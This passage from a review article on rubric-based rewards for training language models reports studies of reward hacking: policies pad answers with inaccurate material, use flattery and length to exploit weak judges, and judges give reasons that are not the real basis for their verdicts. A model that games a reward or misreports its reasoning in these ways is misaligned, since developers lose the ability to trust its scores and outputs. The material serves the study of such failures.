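- **In the judge's prompt.** An untrained judge reads the annotations for a scenario, including the written explanations, and uses them as guidance when it compares two new messages for that scenario.
- **As training data.** A generative reward model learns to predict the preferences and leak labels. It then compares new messages without seeing any annotations.

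The judge, the reward model and the policy all started from the same small language model, so the policy couldn't improve by copying a stronger one. Both versions also had a handcrafted penalty for very short messages, because an almost empty email leaks nothing. A third version used an existing reward that searches for listed words, with its own training data.

The table shows the share of test messages that neither leaked nor omitted anything important.

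| Policy | Before training | Word search | Trained reward model | Annotations in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 24.1% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 25.7% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 21.9% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Putting the annotations in the judge's prompt worked best for all three policies. Without them, using the same untrained judge as a reward made the policies worse. Training on the annotations also made the judge a reasonable reward model, raising its accuracy on the test preferences from 43–52% to 77–83%. Even the best of these policies was far behind GPT-5.5, at 63.2%.

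The reward model was trained without the written explanations and omission labels that were included in the judge's prompt, and, as this would predict, its policies omitted important information more often. The Nemotron policy trained on it omitted something important in 62.4% of messages, compared with 51.2% for the policy with annotations in the judge's prompt, though it leaked slightly less often (27.8% compared with 28.6%). A reward model trained on everything the annotators wrote might have done better.

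The test may also have favoured putting annotations in the judge's prompt, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the messages using the human annotations for each test scenario, much as the judge had in training. The annotations did make the grading more consistent, raising agreement between judges about leaks from a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 to 0.71. But no people graded the trained policies' messages.

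Annotations in a prompt help only with the scenario they were written for, so training on ten times as many scenarios takes ten times as many annotations. A trained reward model can score messages for new scenarios without further human work.

### When a full score is a worse answer

The café rubric has no criterion for length or general accuracy. A 1,500-word answer that meets all five criteria would score 1.00, even if it also recommended a delivery company that doesn't exist. Training on this reward therefore encourages a policy to add material but does little to make that material accurate.

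In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), a Scale AI team that includes some of the researchers behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, observed this in medicine and science. In the medical experiment with a strong judge, three leading language models preferred the trained policy's response for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's response for 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

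The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell slightly. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. However, the evidence is correlational, and language models made the judgements both with and without the rubric. Patients or doctors might have valued the extra detail more.

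The same policy's HealthBench score kept rising throughout training. A higher HealthBench score, the main evidence in *Rubrics as Rewards*, can therefore accompany answers that strong judges like less overall.

One reply is to write better rubrics. Viswanathan and colleagues found that early policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response, so they added a criterion against excessive or off-topic material to every checklist. The Auto-Rubric criteria include conciseness, and the policy trained with them scored higher on Arena-Hard with style correction than without it. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes separate criteria for technical errors and unrelated content in a rubric for a report on network failures.

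Developers can also change the rubric as the policy changes. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) compared responses during training to find new criteria, and reported gains of up to 8 percentage points over using only human-written rubrics. This is similar to collecting new labels for a reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for the policy to learn a template that satisfies the whole list, but it can't help with qualities missing from the list.

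### Mistakes by the judge

A complete rubric would still need an accurate judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini, the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three leading models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

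Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted part of what a criterion required, gave credit for something the response only implied, or accepted a related point instead of the right one. In the café example, a judge might mark "at least two ways" as met when the response gives only one idea for attracting cyclists. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length as further ways for a policy to exploit a judge.

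Narrower questions leave less room for this. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritizes checks that a program can run and shows the judge only the material it needs for each criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the scores from the leading models peaked, while the weak judge's scores kept rising.

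A judge that compares two responses may also decide on a winner first and fill in the criteria to match. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge with rewards only for picking the right response. The accuracy of its choices rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the accuracy of its verdicts on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. They then added a reward for agreeing with a second model that saw one criterion at a time and never saw the final choice. Together with guidance from example rubrics, this raised the two figures to 76.7% and 65.8%. The reasons a judge gives for a score are therefore not always the real ones, which weakens the argument that rubrics are easy to inspect.

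### Stories

The evidence is thinnest for fiction, where quality is hardest to put into words, although several papers have tried. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) describes a nine-element academic rubric for fiction, reviewed by creative writing professors, that includes narrative voice, characterisation, setting and dialogue. For training, *UniCreative* (2026) has a language model write five criteria for each request, and suggests plot structure, consistent characters, foreshadowing, atmosphere and pacing for long stories. *Writer-R1* (2026) uses rubrics for each writing task both as instructions to the policy and as its reward.

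A judge can check fairly objectively whether a story resolves its foreshadowing, but whether it "has a distinctive narrative voice" depends almost entirely on the judge's own taste, which the rubric doesn't describe. For criteria like this, a rubric is close to an ordinary learned reward with a label attached. It could still help by making the judge consider voice, but testing whether the judge recognises a good voice would require human comparisons of the stories.

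### What developers say they use

In their own accounts of released systems from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-4o, Step 3.5 Flash and Meta's character chatbot, developers still describe using learned scores, often alongside other signals such as reference responses.

Much of the research on rubrics also comes from companies, including Scale AI and Alibaba, but experiments on small open models don't show how a company trains its products. The rubric that Gaebler and colleagues made from Anthropic's principles doesn't show how Anthropic itself rewards Claude's writing, either.
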